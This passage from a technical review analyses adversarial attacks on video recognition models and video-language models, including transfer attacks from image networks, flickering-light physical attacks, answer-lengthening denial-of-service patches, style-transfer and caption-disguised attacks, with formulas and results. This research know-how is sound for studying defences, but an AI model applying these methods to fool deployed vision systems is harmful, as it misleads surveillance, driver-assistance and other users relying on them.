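The method helped much less when the gradients came from TPN, beating the one-step attack by less than a percentage point against SlowFast. Wei and colleagues attribute this small gain to TPN being less sensitive to temporal patterns. The method is also slow because every step requires computing 15 gradients.

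### Using an image model instead

An image classifier has no temporal pattern to overfit to. The same four researchers, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, therefore computed perturbations on networks trained only on still pictures. Their image-to-video attack, I2V, processes each frame separately and minimises

$$\cos\bigl(f(x_t+E_t),\, f(x_t)\bigr)$$

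where *f* gives the features from a middle layer of the image network. The attack needs no label for the frame. It only pushes the altered frame's features towards a right angle with the clean ones. If these were the features just before the final layer, the score for the correct label would fall, because in a correct prediction that label's weights point in much the same direction as the clean features.

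The attack transfers because image and video networks compute partly similar features. Wei and colleagues found this similarity on 400 clips, and found that perturbations computed on a video network also disturbed an image network's features. V-BAD had also used image networks, in 2019, but it had to query the target model to correct the patterns they produced.

Using four image networks together, I2V fooled the six video models on 77.88% of Kinetics-400 videos and 65.68% of UCF-101 videos, more than temporal translation did using a video model. On Kinetics-400, ResNet-101 alone reached 75%, while each of the other three networks reached between 54% and 58%. All six targets were built on 3D versions of ResNet, which probably helped. When Li and colleagues tested a later version of the attack on four video transformers, it succeeded on 37% to 56% of videos.

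### Making neighbouring frames dissimilar

I2V would produce the same perturbations if the frames were in a different order. Wang, Guo and Wang, in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* (2023), added two terms that connect the frames. One blends pairs of frames and requires the blended perturbation to disrupt the blended picture. The other lowers the similarity between neighbouring frames after the attack:

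$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos\bigl(f(x_t+E_t),\, f(x_{t+1}+E_{t+1})\bigr)$$

Neighbouring frames of a natural video look alike, and video models use the small differences between them to recognise motion. An attack can be computed on an image network instead of the video model because the two give closely correlated values for the similarity between neighbouring frames (correlations of 0.91 to 0.997).

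These are the average fooling rates on UCF-101:

| Image network | I2V | With blending | With dissimilar neighbours | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39.4% | 41.6% | 43.1% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 36.3% | 41.9% | 36.8% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 36.6% | 44.1% | 38.6% | 46.7% |

Making neighbours dissimilar added between 0.5 and 6.1 percentage points. On Kinetics-400, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 2.4. The term that does this also needs a small weight. With ten times the chosen weight, the attack using VGG-16 did slightly worse on UCF-101 than plain I2V.

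*Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to build a universal perturbation, BTC-UAP, with 32 frames trained entirely on still pictures. Each training step adds one frame of the perturbation to a picture and makes the result dissimilar to both the clean picture and versions of it with neighbouring perturbation frames added, up to two frames away. Since the underlying picture is the same in all those versions, only the perturbation can make them differ.

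On Kinetics-400, BTC-UAP had an average fooling rate of 79.31%, compared with 65.90% for a universal version of I2V. On UCF-101, the rates were 51.96% and 30.48%. Some of this gain comes from random noise added during training, but for the same amount of computation, comparing neighbouring frames helped more than adding extra noise samples.

The perturbation is also time-invariant. Kim and colleagues repeated its 32 frames to cover 64-frame clips and shifted them by up to eight frames, and the attack still worked. A cycle of only two frames performed comparably. Two strong patterns that alternate on every frame could produce visible flicker, but the researchers did not test the attack with viewers.

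### Keeping neighbouring frames consistent

Li, Ni and Pang argue for the opposite approach. In their view, making neighbouring frames dissimilar sends the attack in a different direction on each frame, and these directions can partly cancel. Their 2025 attack, BMTC (background mixup-induced temporal consistency), works as follows:

1. It takes a frame from one video of each class and removes the people and objects involved in the action. The substitute model learns to recognise each remaining background as an extra class.
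2. An agent trained by reinforcement learning picks a background for each frame of the clip under attack. The attack blends 20% of the background with 80% of the frame. One of the agent's rewards favours similar backgrounds in neighbouring frames.
3. Starting from this blend, ten PGD steps push the prediction towards the action that the background came from. An added term favours similar gradients in neighbouring frames.

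A 20% blend could change a pixel value by up to 51 grey levels, but clipping limits the final change to 16, so only a faint trace of the background can remain.

The full attack succeeded on an average of 66.3% of videos across the six video models on UCF-101. The average fell to 55.5% without the gradient term and to 61.4% without the reward for similar backgrounds. Against the four transformers on Kinetics-400, BMTC reached 58% to 73%, while temporal translation reached 32% to 51%.

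BMTC also outperformed the attack by Wang and colleagues, by 66.3% to 51.5% on UCF-101 and 75.7% to 68.4% on Kinetics-400. This comparison provides little evidence about consistency because BMTC used video models as substitutes, while the other attack used image models. The agent's rewards also included success against three other models, which the paper calls black-box targets. If these were among the models tested, BMTC had feedback from its targets and was not purely a transfer attack.

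### Which direction transfers better

Wang and colleagues measure consistency between frames by their features, which they make dissimilar, while Li and colleagues measure it by gradients, which they make similar. These aims conflict in practice because similar gradients on two similar frames produce similar perturbations, which tend to leave the frames' features similar too.

Each term improved the attack it was added to, by 8 to 12 percentage points for the consistency term in BMTC and by at most 6.1 for the term used by Wang and colleagues. No test combines the two terms in one attack. Both may help because they correct different faults. Perturbations from an image model don't target motion, so disrupting the similarity between frames adds something new. Perturbations from a video model already vary over time in a way that suits that model, and making the gradients more alike may reduce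 the overfitting, as averaging over shifts does.

Researchers have not settled on one direction. In November 2025, *From Pretrain to Pain* returned to dissimilar neighbours in an attack on models fine-tuned from public video models. The attacker uses only the public model and does not need to know what task the target model was fine-tuned for. The paper's "temporal consistency loss" is confusingly named because it breaks consistency, whereas a similarly named term in BMTC does the opposite.

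There is less evidence about how visible the perturbations are. The main tests of all these attacks used the same limit of 16 grey levels. Li and colleagues print example frames from two videos and describe BMTC's changes as almost imperceptible compared with those of temporal translation. Printed frames can't show whether a perturbation flickers, though, and consistency over time should matter most for flicker. Li and colleagues also write that people easily notice changes of up to 32 grey levels, the limit at which the attack succeeded on 84% to 100% of videos. The 2022 paper on temporal translation acknowledges that its perturbations are inconsistent over time and suggests that a defence could look for this.

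### Models that read only some of the frames

Language models that answer questions about video often skip most of the frames, so a sparse attack may miss the ones they process. Suppose a model samples eight frames at regular intervals from a 300-frame video. If an attacker changes one frame without knowing which ones the model will sample, the chance of hitting a sampled frame is 8 in 300, or 2.7%. Changing 30% of the frames would affect 2.4 of the eight on average, leaving the model five or six clean frames.

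Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, measured how much this kind of sparsity weakens an attack. They used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about still images, to compute perturbations for 30% of a video's frames. They either left the other frames clean or extended the perturbations to them by moving each perturbation along with the optical flow, interpolating between perturbations, or copying each one unchanged to the frames that followed. No pixel value could change by more than 16 grey levels.

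The table shows how often the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

| Target | 30% of frames only | Moved with flow | Interpolated | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 37.7% | 34.0% | 44.6% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 23.3% | 32.1% | 39.7% | 45.5% |
| VideoChat | 23.7% | 42.3% | 54.6% | 63.1% |
| Video-LLaMA | 45.9% | 62.4% | 71.2% | 74.9% |
| Average | 32.7% | 42.7% | 52.6% | 58.0% |

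Copying worked best for every model. Huang and colleagues suggest that moving a perturbation along the flow distorts it and that interpolation weakens it.

An attack can perturb every frame and still transfer poorly. FMM, an earlier white-box attack, uses optical flow to select 30% of the frames. Extending its perturbations to the whole video raised its average success rate only from 17.3% to 20.6%.

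The lower rates in these tests may not reflect real damage. In one test, FMM turned 20.7% of Video-LLaMA's correct answers into wrong ones, yet the model's overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.1%. Slightly more answers must have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so much of that 20.7% could be ordinary variation. The copied perturbations cut Video-LLaMA's accuracy to 17.1%, a drop far too large to be ordinary variation.

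### Perturbations that follow the motion

*CAVALRY-V* avoids the sampling problem by using a generator network to perturb every frame. The generator first learns from still images and then from batches of frames taken from the same video, which should encourage it to treat similar frames alike. To check this, the researchers defined normalised flow consistency:

$$\mathrm{NFC} = 1 - \frac{\|W(E_{t-1}) - E_t\|_2}{\|E_t\|_2}$$

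*W* moves the previous frame's perturbation along the video's optical flow. A perturbation that follows the motion exactly scores 1. Independent random noise of equal strength in both frames should score about 1 − √2, or −0.41, and the measured score for uniform noise was −0.53. CAVALRY-V scored 0.84, while two rival generators scored −4.07 and −5.99.

The formula doesn't support the paper's interpretation of such low negative scores as perturbations that move against the video's content. If the perturbations in neighbouring frames are equally strong, the score can't fall below −1, even if they are exact opposites. A score of −4.07 requires the earlier perturbation to be at least four times as strong as the later one. The rivals' scores must therefore reflect large changes in strength, or an average dominated by a few frames with very weak perturbations.

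Following the motion has not been shown to help an attack transfer. CAVALRY-V's later training stages improved the attack, but they also added new questions and answers, so they don't isolate the effect of consistency. X-Transfer, which adds one fixed pattern to every frame, was the strongest competing attack on most of the seven target models. On GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model from 2025, CAVALRY-V lowered the benchmark score from 1.88 to 1.70, and X-Transfer lowered it to 1.71. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the score fell from 1.59 to 1.39 with CAVALRY-V and to 1.44 with X-Transfer.

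### What survives when a model combines frames

Even if a perturbed frame is in the sample, combining it with other frames can weaken its effect. Suppose a model averages the features of 16 frames. A shift in one frame's features moves the average by only a sixteenth of the shift's size. If the features of all 16 frames shift by the same amount but in unrelated directions, the average moves by about a quarter of that amount. If they all shift in the same direction, the average moves by the full amount.

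Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, attribute the failure of existing attacks in their tests to this kind of dilution. They wanted to make a model produce extremely long answers, which could delay a system that has to respond quickly, such as one that advises a driver. They adapted two attacks designed for still images, but these barely lengthened the answers. They concluded that combining frames filters out weak perturbations that differ from frame to frame.

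Their own white-box attack covers part of every frame with the same universal patch. On driving videos, Qwen3-VL-4B normally answered in two tokens (short pieces of text). A patch of 96 by 96 pixels raised the average to 172.6 tokens, while noise with a per-pixel limit left it at two. The patch raised the average to 371.4 tokens when the model received eight frames instead of 16.

These results fit the dilution account but don't test it directly. The patch and the noise differ in strength and in how they change the picture, and the noise, like the patch, appears to have been the same in every frame. Tang and colleagues attribute the noise's failure to the model's resistance to small pixel changes. A direct test would keep the strength fixed and compare one patch repeated throughout the video with a different patch on each frame.

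Different pixel patterns can also shift the features in the same direction, so a perturbation that varies between frames does not necessarily cancel out. Results from Huang and colleagues and from CAVALRY-V show that small changes across all frames can still cause wrong answers after the combining step. Making a model that normally answers in two tokens write hundreds may simply require a stronger signal.

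## Replacing sparsity with smoothness over time

An attack can also alter every frame and try to make the change gradual. In *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor tinted each frame evenly and varied the tint over time, so that a viewer might mistake the perturbation for a change in the lighting. A very faint flicker was enough when they computed it for a single video. A flicker that works on any video has to be much stronger, and they acknowledge that people can see it.

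### The argument against sparsity

Wei and colleagues had presented sparse perturbations as imperceptible. Pony and colleagues call sparsity "undesirable" instead. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. People notice a perturbation because it looks unnatural, and not only because it is large.
2. A change confined to a few frames looks unnatural.
3. Software that checks images for adversarial perturbations finds sparse ones for the same reason.
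4. Ordinary videos often contain colour shifts across the whole picture, for example when the lighting changes.

If all four are true, an attacker should spread the perturbation over the whole clip and make it resemble a change of light.

The first premise is reasonable and explains why MAP can be misleading. The second is less certain because, as Mu and colleagues argued, a single frame is on screen only briefly. Pony and colleagues did not compare their attack with a sparse one. In a later viewing test by Hwang and colleagues, people easily noticed the flickering but rarely noticed a single altered frame.

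The third premise confuses how many frames an attack changes with whether it leaves a pattern within each frame. Software that checks each frame separately can't tell whether the neighbouring frames are clean, so it can only look for a suspicious pattern within the frame. An attack that puts such a pattern in every frame gives the software more chances to find one. An even tint could escape this kind of check because it has no such pattern. That is a reason to avoid patterns, but not an argument against changing only a few frames. The paper also reports no test with a detector.

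Colour shifts are common in ordinary video, such as when a cloud passes over the sun, but a tint that reverses on every frame looks unnatural. The attack therefore needs to control how quickly the colour changes.

### One colour offset for each frame

The attack adds the same three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, to every pixel in a frame. The attacker therefore optimises 3*T* numbers for a clip of *T* frames. The I3D network in the main experiments takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, so the attacker adjusts 270 numbers instead of about 13.5 million.

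Write *E*ₜ for the three offsets in frame *t*. The attack minimises

$$\lambda\bigl[\beta_1 D_1(E)+\beta_2 D_2(E)\bigr]+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(X_n+E)$$

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and *N* is the number of videos that the perturbation has to work on. The other two terms penalise size and change over time:

$$D_1=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t}\|E_t\|_2^2$$

$$D_2=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t}\Bigl(\|E_{t+1}-E_t\|_2^2+\|E_{t+1}-2E_t+E_{t-1}\|_2^2\Bigr)$$

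Pony and colleagues call *D*₁ thickness and *D*₂ roughness. The first part of *D*₂ is the difference between neighbouring frames, which a viewer would see as flicker. The second is the change in that difference, which is zero while the picture brightens at a steady rate and large when the tint suddenly spikes or reverses. The formula treats the first frame as following the last, so the penalty also covers the jump when the pattern repeats.

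The results use simpler versions of both measures. Thickness is the average size of an offset, which is the same as MAP, and roughness is the average difference between neighbouring frames. Both are percentages of the full pixel range, so 1% is about 2.6 grey levels. These made-up offsets for one colour over six frames all have a thickness of 1 unit:

| Pattern | Offsets | Thickness | Roughness |
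|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tint | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow wave | 0, 1.5, 1.5, 0, −1.5, −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal on every frame | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 2 |
| One altered frame | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |

Roughness is at most twice the thickness, and a single altered frame always reaches that maximum. The roughness penalty therefore favours spreading a change of a given total size over the clip, whereas the l2,1 penalty favours concentrating it.

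### Stopping once the label is wrong

The adversarial loss pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, but only until that label has a small lead. It starts from the gap between the correct label's probability and the highest probability of any wrong label, plus a margin *m*:

$$a=p_y-\max_{k\neq y}p_k+m,\qquad \ell=\max\Bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(\tfrac{a^2}{m},\,a\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Suppose *m* is 0.05, the correct label has a probability of 0.60 and the strongest wrong label has 0.30. Then *a* and the loss are both 0.35. If the probabilities change to 0.40 and 0.42, the model already predicts the wrong label, *a* is 0.03 and the loss is only 0.018. Once the wrong label leads by 0.05 or more, the loss is zero and optimisation can then focus on making the flicker smaller and smoother.

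An example in the appendix follows this process on one video. Thickness and roughness rose at first, and the label changed at step 40. Both measures then fell as the penalties began to dominate. By step 600, the wrong label's lead had settled at 0.05, where the squared part of the loss kept it.

This helps explain why the final flicker can be so faint. But it is only just strong enough to change the label, so a small disturbance such as video compression might restore the correct label.

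### Smaller or smoother

To compare the two penalties, Pony and colleagues attacked a clip of someone juggling, once with only the thickness penalty and once with only the roughness penalty. They chose this clip because it was hard to attack and would make the difference easy to see. The appendix has a similar comparison in which much smaller perturbations were enough.

| Example | Penalty | Thickness | Roughness |
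|---|---|---|---|
| Juggling | Thickness only | 2.97% | 4.84% |
| Juggling | Roughness only | 7.45% | 2.20% |
| Appendix example | Thickness only | 0.87% | 1.24% |
| Appendix example | Roughness only | 1.66% | 0.60% |

Both juggling perturbations fooled I3D. The smoother one was larger, at about 19 grey levels instead of 8, but Pony and colleagues judged it less noticeable. If they are right, MAP ranks these two perturbations in the wrong order of noticeability.

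With only the thickness penalty, roughness was 81% of the maximum possible for a perturbation of that size, so the tint must have changed sharply on most frames. With only the roughness penalty, the optimiser could have produced a steady tint, which has zero roughness, but it didn't. This suggests that I3D's label for this clip depended on how the colour changed over time, and that a constant shift would not have caused a misclassification.

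The comparison supports the premise that a perturbation's size alone doesn't determine how visible it is. But both perturbations cover the whole clip, so the comparison can't show that sparsity makes an attack easier to see. It also relies on the researchers' own impression of one video.

### From one video to any video

Flickers computed separately for each of hundreds of Kinetics-400 videos fooled I3D every time, with an average thickness of 1.0%. A universal flicker more than fifteen times as thick still failed on some videos. The table also includes R(2+1)D, R3D and MC3, 18-layer networks that take 16-frame clips and combine spatial and temporal information in different ways.

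| Network | Attack | Thickness | Roughness | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | One video | 1.0% | 0.83% | 100% |
| I3D | All videos of one class | 13.0% | 10.6% | 90.2% |
| I3D | Universal | 15.5% | 15.7% | 93.0% |
| I3D | Universal and time-invariant | 18.0% | 14.0% | 83.1% |
| R(2+1)D | One video | 2.4% | 2.1% | 93.0% |
| R(2+1)D | Universal | 18.1% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| R3D | Universal | 17.8% | 25.5% | 90.3% |
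| MC3 | Universal | 18.3% | 24.5% | 77.1% |

A thickness of 15.5% is an average offset of about 40 grey levels, compared with fewer than three for an attack on a single video. Against R3D, the tint changed by an average of 65 grey levels from one frame to the next, which is too much to look like a subtle change in the lighting. Limiting the attack to one activity didn't help much, as the average thickness over 100 separately attacked classes was still 13.0%.

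A universal flicker is probably harder to find because it has few adjustable values. A universal attack that perturbs pixels separately has millions of values to fit to its training videos, but the flicker has 270 for I3D and only 48 for the 16-frame networks.

Much of the universal attack's success also comes from the strength of the flicker, whatever its pattern. Pony and colleagues compared it with a shuffled version of the same offsets and with a random sequence of its lowest and highest values. These are the fooling rates on I3D for different limits on each offset:

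| Limit | Universal flicker | Shuffled | Random extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 29.3% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |

At the highest limit, random flicker fooled I3D on nearly half the videos. The optimised pattern was about twice as effective, so the arrangement of the offsets matters. But shuffling mixed up the colours as well as the frames, so the test can't isolate the effect of frame order.

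The flicker also transferred between the three 16-frame networks. At the 20% limit, a pattern computed on one of them fooled another on 56% to 75% of videos, 12 to 17 percentage points more than the best random flicker. All three networks share a basic design and were trained on the same dataset. Pony and colleagues could not test transfer to or from I3D because its clips have a different format.

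Thickness and roughness aren't enough to determine whether flickering is less visible than a sparse attack. Hwang and colleagues changed one frame in 32 by at most two grey levels and fooled a different version of I3D on 83% of videos. By the definitions above, that perturbation has a thickness of at most 0.02% and a roughness of at most 0.05%, far below the flicker's 1.0% and 0.83%. Like MAP, both measures average over all frames, including the clean ones. They also don't measure patterns within a frame, which the flicker was designed to avoid.

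### Flickering a light bulb

Since the perturbation is just a changing colour, an attacker can produce it with a lamp, without access to the video file. Pony and colleagues used a Wi-Fi-controlled colour LED bulb in a room where a person performed actions in front of a camera. I3D processed the most recent 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds of video, and predicted the action twice a second.

The physical setup required several adjustments:

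- A lamp can't shine with negative brightness, so they set the normal lighting to about half the bulb's maximum. The attack could then darken the scene as well as brighten it.
- They calibrated the bulb's colours to the camera, which responds differently to red, green and blue.
- The bulb takes time to change colour, so the pattern had to be smooth for practical reasons as well as to avoid notice.
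- The lamp isn't synchronised with the classifier, so the perturbation had to be time-invariant. During training, they shifted the pattern by a random number of frames each time, with the end wrapping round to the beginning.

In one version of the test, the attacker knew the scene beforehand. Pony and colleagues recorded a clean video, computed a flicker for it and played it through the bulb in a similar scene, with the person in a different position and different clothes. In their example, the person was ironing. When the flicker began, the probability of "ironing" fell and I3D's prediction switched to "drawing". The effect lagged behind both the start and the end of the flicker because the 90-frame buffer took time to fill with altered frames and then to clear.

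Real lamplight adds different amounts to different pixels, because a white shirt reflects more of it than a dark wall and nearby objects receive more than distant ones. The attack still worked, so the even tint must be a good enough approximation, at least in the filmed scenes.

The other version uses a universal flicker and needs no knowledge of the scene or the action. Pony and colleagues write that this pattern is visible, but suggest that it could still work where nobody is watching or where a viewer sees the flickering without suspecting an attack. In the second case, the perturbation is perceptible but looks natural.

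The evidence from the physical test consists of demonstration videos and the ironing example, with no fooling rate. The attack's 93% fooling rate comes from digitally altered videos and applies only to I3D, but *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, reports it as the flickering bulb's rate on several networks, including I3D, R3D and MC3.

The researchers also became more cautious about whether people can see the flicker. An early preprint called it practically unnoticeable, but the version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, says it "in some cases may be unnoticeable". The 2023 survey still describes the colour offset as practically unnoticed by people. The cautious wording fits the results better, because people would notice the universal flicker, though they might miss the single-video one.

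### Smoothness in later attacks

*NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) used the same two penalties and a similar bulb to attack neural video compression. A compressor saves data by predicting each frame from earlier ones, and flickering makes those predictions worse. In the physical test, the bulb lowered picture quality by up to 6.5 decibels and increased the amount of data by up to 1.6 times.

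Chang, Sheybani and colleagues also tested classifiers that receive the decompressed video. On Jester hand gestures, a flicker computed for each video fooled I3D, SlowFast and TPN on 96% to 98% of clips. A universal flicker computed on a different network fooled them on 83% to 86%. These were digital tests, and the bulb experiment measured only compression. They call the flicker imperceptible but report no viewing test. Their two aims conflict, because the attack on compression needs neighbouring frames to differ, while the roughness penalty keeps them similar.

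Thickness and roughness depend only on the perturbation, so the same flicker gets the same score in a video of a dim, still room as in one of a concert with flashing lights, although it would be much easier to see in the room. *FeatureFool* (2025) instead measures the attacked video, using a temporal inconsistency index adapted from research on applying artistic styles to video. The index shifts a frame to follow the motion in the video, compares it with the corresponding frame and averages the squared differences over the clip. Higher values mean more flicker.

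The index rose with the attack's success. As the researchers increased the attack's strength setting from 0.1 to 1.0, the fooling rate on C3D rose from 29% to 95% and the index from 2.0 to 10.6. On I3D, the fooling rate rose from 26% to 96% and the index from 3.2 to 7.7. The researchers measured smoothness after the attack, whereas Pony and colleagues included it in the optimisation.

### Preserving natural movement

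Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* that staying close to the original movement doesn't guarantee a natural one. Their attack on skeleton-based action recognition, which works from joint positions, therefore also tries to keep the movement realistic. Most small changes to a set of joint positions produce a movement that no real person would make. A knee that trembles by a centimetre on every frame stays close to its original path but looks wrong, because people are very sensitive to unnatural body movement.

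Their attack uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic examples by removing noise in many small steps. The attack picks a wrong label at random and then repeats this cycle, up to 2,000 times:

1. Choose a noise level and add that much noise to both the original movement and the current attacked version.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove a little noise from each, giving the model the correct label for the original and the wrong label for the attacked version.
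3. Use the differences between the two movements, before and after this denoising step, to update the attacked version.
4. Query the classifier and stop if its label is wrong.

The direction of each change comes from what the diffusion model has learned about how people move during different actions, which is meant to keep the result realistic. The attack uses no gradients from the classifier.

The update in the published algorithm includes the gap between the attacked and original movements, which is supposed to keep them close. Puzzlingly, the algorithm adds this gap to the attacked movement, which would push the two apart.

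The researchers measure naturalness with the fourth derivative of each joint's position over time, reasoning that muscles produce smooth movements. Lower scores mean smoother motion. This measure is much more sensitive to jitter than the flickering attack's roughness measure. If a joint is out of place by one unit in a single frame, the absolute changes in the differences between neighbouring frames total 2 units, while those in the fourth differences (1, −4, 6, −4 and 1) total 16. The printed formula averages the derivative without taking its absolute value, so positive and negative values would cancel, but the researchers presumably used absolute values in practice.

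They compared the attack with the iterative gradient-sign method and with SMART, an earlier skeleton attack that limits how far the movement's dynamics can depart from the original. Each cell gives the success rate, then the naturalness score. The first two rows are averages over four classifiers.

| Dataset | Gradient-sign | SMART | Diffusion-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100STYLE | 79.2% / 169.3 | 34.2% / 111.3 | 100% / 16.4 |
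| HDM05 | 90.2% / 1,284.6 | 72.9% / 991.5 | 99.8% / 184.5 |
| NTU60 | 95.1% / 399.0 | 67.6% / 403.9 | 100% / 395.8 |

On 100STYLE, a high-quality motion-capture dataset, the new attack was far smoother and succeeded every time. On NTU60, whose recordings are noisy, the naturalness scores were almost the same, and the gradient-sign method did better on a measure that compares the attacked movements as a group with real ones (3.7 compared with 10.5, where lower is better). Chang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noise already in the data, which hides the noise that other attacks add.

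The classifiers also had a defence that adds random noise to the input, which puts gradient-based attacks at a disadvantage. When the researchers adapted SMART to this defence by averaging its gradients over many random versions of the input, its success rate against one classifier rose from 42.7% to 81%. SMART's naturalness score became much worse, rising from 97.7 to 341.4, so the new attack kept its advantage in smoothness. In a separate test, the new attack still succeeded on 97.5% of the 100STYLE movements when it could not query the classifier until it had finished.

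Volunteers also looked at batches of original and attacked movements of the same action and picked out the ones they thought were altered. The researchers report that their attack was the hardest to spot, but they don't say how many volunteers took part.

These viewers saw moving skeletons, whereas someone watching a security camera sees the video itself. An attacker who can edit the joint positions directly could use this method unchanged. An attacker who can alter only the video would have to find pixel changes that make the pose estimator output the chosen movement, and those changes could be visible even if the skeleton moves naturally.

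## Large changes meant to look natural

An altered video can escape suspicion if the change is imperceptible or if it looks natural, meaning that viewers notice it but take it for ordinary content or editing, such as a colour filter or a caption. People can see the universal flicker from a light bulb, so it would have to look natural.

An attacker who only needs the video to look natural can drop the limit on how much each pixel changes. Turning a grey wall beige changes thousands of pixels by far more than 16 grey levels, but a viewer who has never seen the wall has no reason to suspect a change. Researchers call these attacks unrestricted, but they still need other limits to keep the video believable, such as requiring the content to stay recognisable, the new style to resemble real footage, or the changes to follow the movement from frame to frame.

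*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) offers a practical argument for studying such attacks. It reports a search that found no compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would have to use indistinguishable changes. A less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't manage one can often use a more visible one.

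### Restyling the whole video

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *StyleFool*, gave a whole video the colours and textures of a different picture. The attack, which appeared at a security conference in 2023, needs only the target model's top label and its probability. An untargeted attack has three stages:

1. Take three representative colours from the video's first frame and three from each candidate style image, then choose the image whose colours are closest. The candidates are frames from other real videos, because the style of a painting would be obvious.
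2. Restyle every frame to match the chosen image.
3. If the model still gives the correct label, use NES gradient estimates to add an ordinary perturbation of up to 5% of the pixel range, measured from the restyled video.

For a targeted attack, the style image comes from a video of the target class.

The restyling step minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\alpha L_{content}+\beta L_{style}+\gamma L_{smooth}\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}L_{temporal}$$

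The content loss keeps the frame's features in an image network close to those of the original, so people and objects stay recognisable. The style loss matches the correlations between features, which capture colours and textures regardless of where they appear. The smoothness loss removes speckle within a frame. The temporal loss discourages flicker by moving each restyled frame along the optical flow and comparing it with the next one.

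The colour rule favours colours near the middle of the video's range over a matching palette, which is not quite what it is meant to do. It adds up the distances between every colour in the video's set and every colour in the image's set. Suppose the video's colours are black, mid-grey and white, one step apart. An image with exactly the same colours has a total distance of 8, while an image with three mid-greys has a total of 6 and would rank higher.

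StyleFool fooled C3D and I3D on all 100 test videos from each of two datasets. Untargeted attacks took between 1,526 and 6,643 queries on average, and V-BAD took 1.6 to 3.3 times as many. More than half of the UCF-101 videos fooled C3D after restyling alone. But keeping the colours plausible can require more queries. In a smaller targeted test on UCF-101, choosing the style by colour alone took 77,642 queries on average, compared with 52,285 for a random style. Cao and colleagues reduced the average to 44,096 by also favouring images that the model confidently assigned to the target class.

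The changes were large. SSIM between the original and attacked videos was only 0.40 to 0.58, and the PSNR figures correspond to a typical change of about 29 to 58 grey levels.

Cao and colleagues recruited 160 people online. Half of them watched 10 attacked and 10 clean videos, one at a time, and rated how natural each looked. They gave positive ratings to 51% of the attacked videos and 57% of the clean ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), which Cao and colleagues took as a sign that the attacked videos stayed comfortable to watch. But a non-significant difference does not show that two groups are equivalent, as Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing altered images on people. A study that is too small or has ratings that are too noisy can miss a real difference. To show equivalence, researchers must decide beforehand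 how large a difference they would ignore, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

The other 80 people saw ten pairs of videos, each showing the original and attacked versions side by side, and judged which were real. They picked only the original 32% of the time, only the attacked version 31%, and both 25%. In the remaining cases they picked neither or couldn't decide. I find this more convincing than the ratings. With SSIM near 0.5, the two versions must have looked different, yet people who picked one did no better than chance. But careless answers could produce the same result. The study discarded answers given in under ten seconds but describes no attention checks, and viewers rated barely more than half of the clean videos positively.

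Cao and colleagues call the changes StyleFool makes "observable but imperceptible", though "natural-looking" describes them better. They tested the attack only on C3D and I3D. Plinskiy and colleagues included StyleFool in their 2026 benchmark of newer models, but their published tables don't list its results separately.

### Floating comments

Some video platforms show viewers' comments floating across the picture. In *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021) disguised an attack as four such comments. An image-captioning model describes the first frame, and the attacker writes the description over the clip in small white letters that move one pixel to the left on each frame. The attacker adjusts only the starting position and transparency of each comment, so the search covers 12 numbers.

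An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses these numbers. Its reward is

$$r=\log(1-p_y)-0.001\cdot \mathrm{overlap}$$

where *p*ᵧ is the model's probability for the correct label. Comments that overlap hide more of the scene, so the attack counts as a failure unless the overlap is zero. This makes adding text less useful than it might seem. In a preliminary test on C3D, two comments fooled the model on 68.3% of videos, four on 79.2% and six on only 73.3%.

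In the main tests, the attack fooled three models on 90% to 99.5% of videos while covering 4.8% to 7.5% of the picture. The average number of queries ranged from 949 to 4,273. Training an agent to place the comments helped most on C3D with UCF-101, where the agent succeeded on 90.1% of videos and the same number of random placements succeeded on 68.8%. For LRCN, the agent succeeded on 99.5% and random placement on 97.4%, so an attacker with enough tries gains little from the agent.

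Chen and colleagues used a saliency map, rather than tests with viewers, to predict what would catch the eye. In their example, the map highlighted a white square but not the comments. This suggests that the comments attract less attention than a square, but it isn't evidence that they would pass as genuine. The published algorithm gives all the comments in a clip the same caption, and four copies of a bland description could look odd even on a platform full of comments. Because the attack is disguised as comments, a defender also knows to look for text, and Chen and colleagues suggest detecting and removing it.

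### Editing inside a diffusion model

An attacker can also use a diffusion model to keep an edit realistic without choosing a style or caption. *ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes its changes inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compressed version of each picture.

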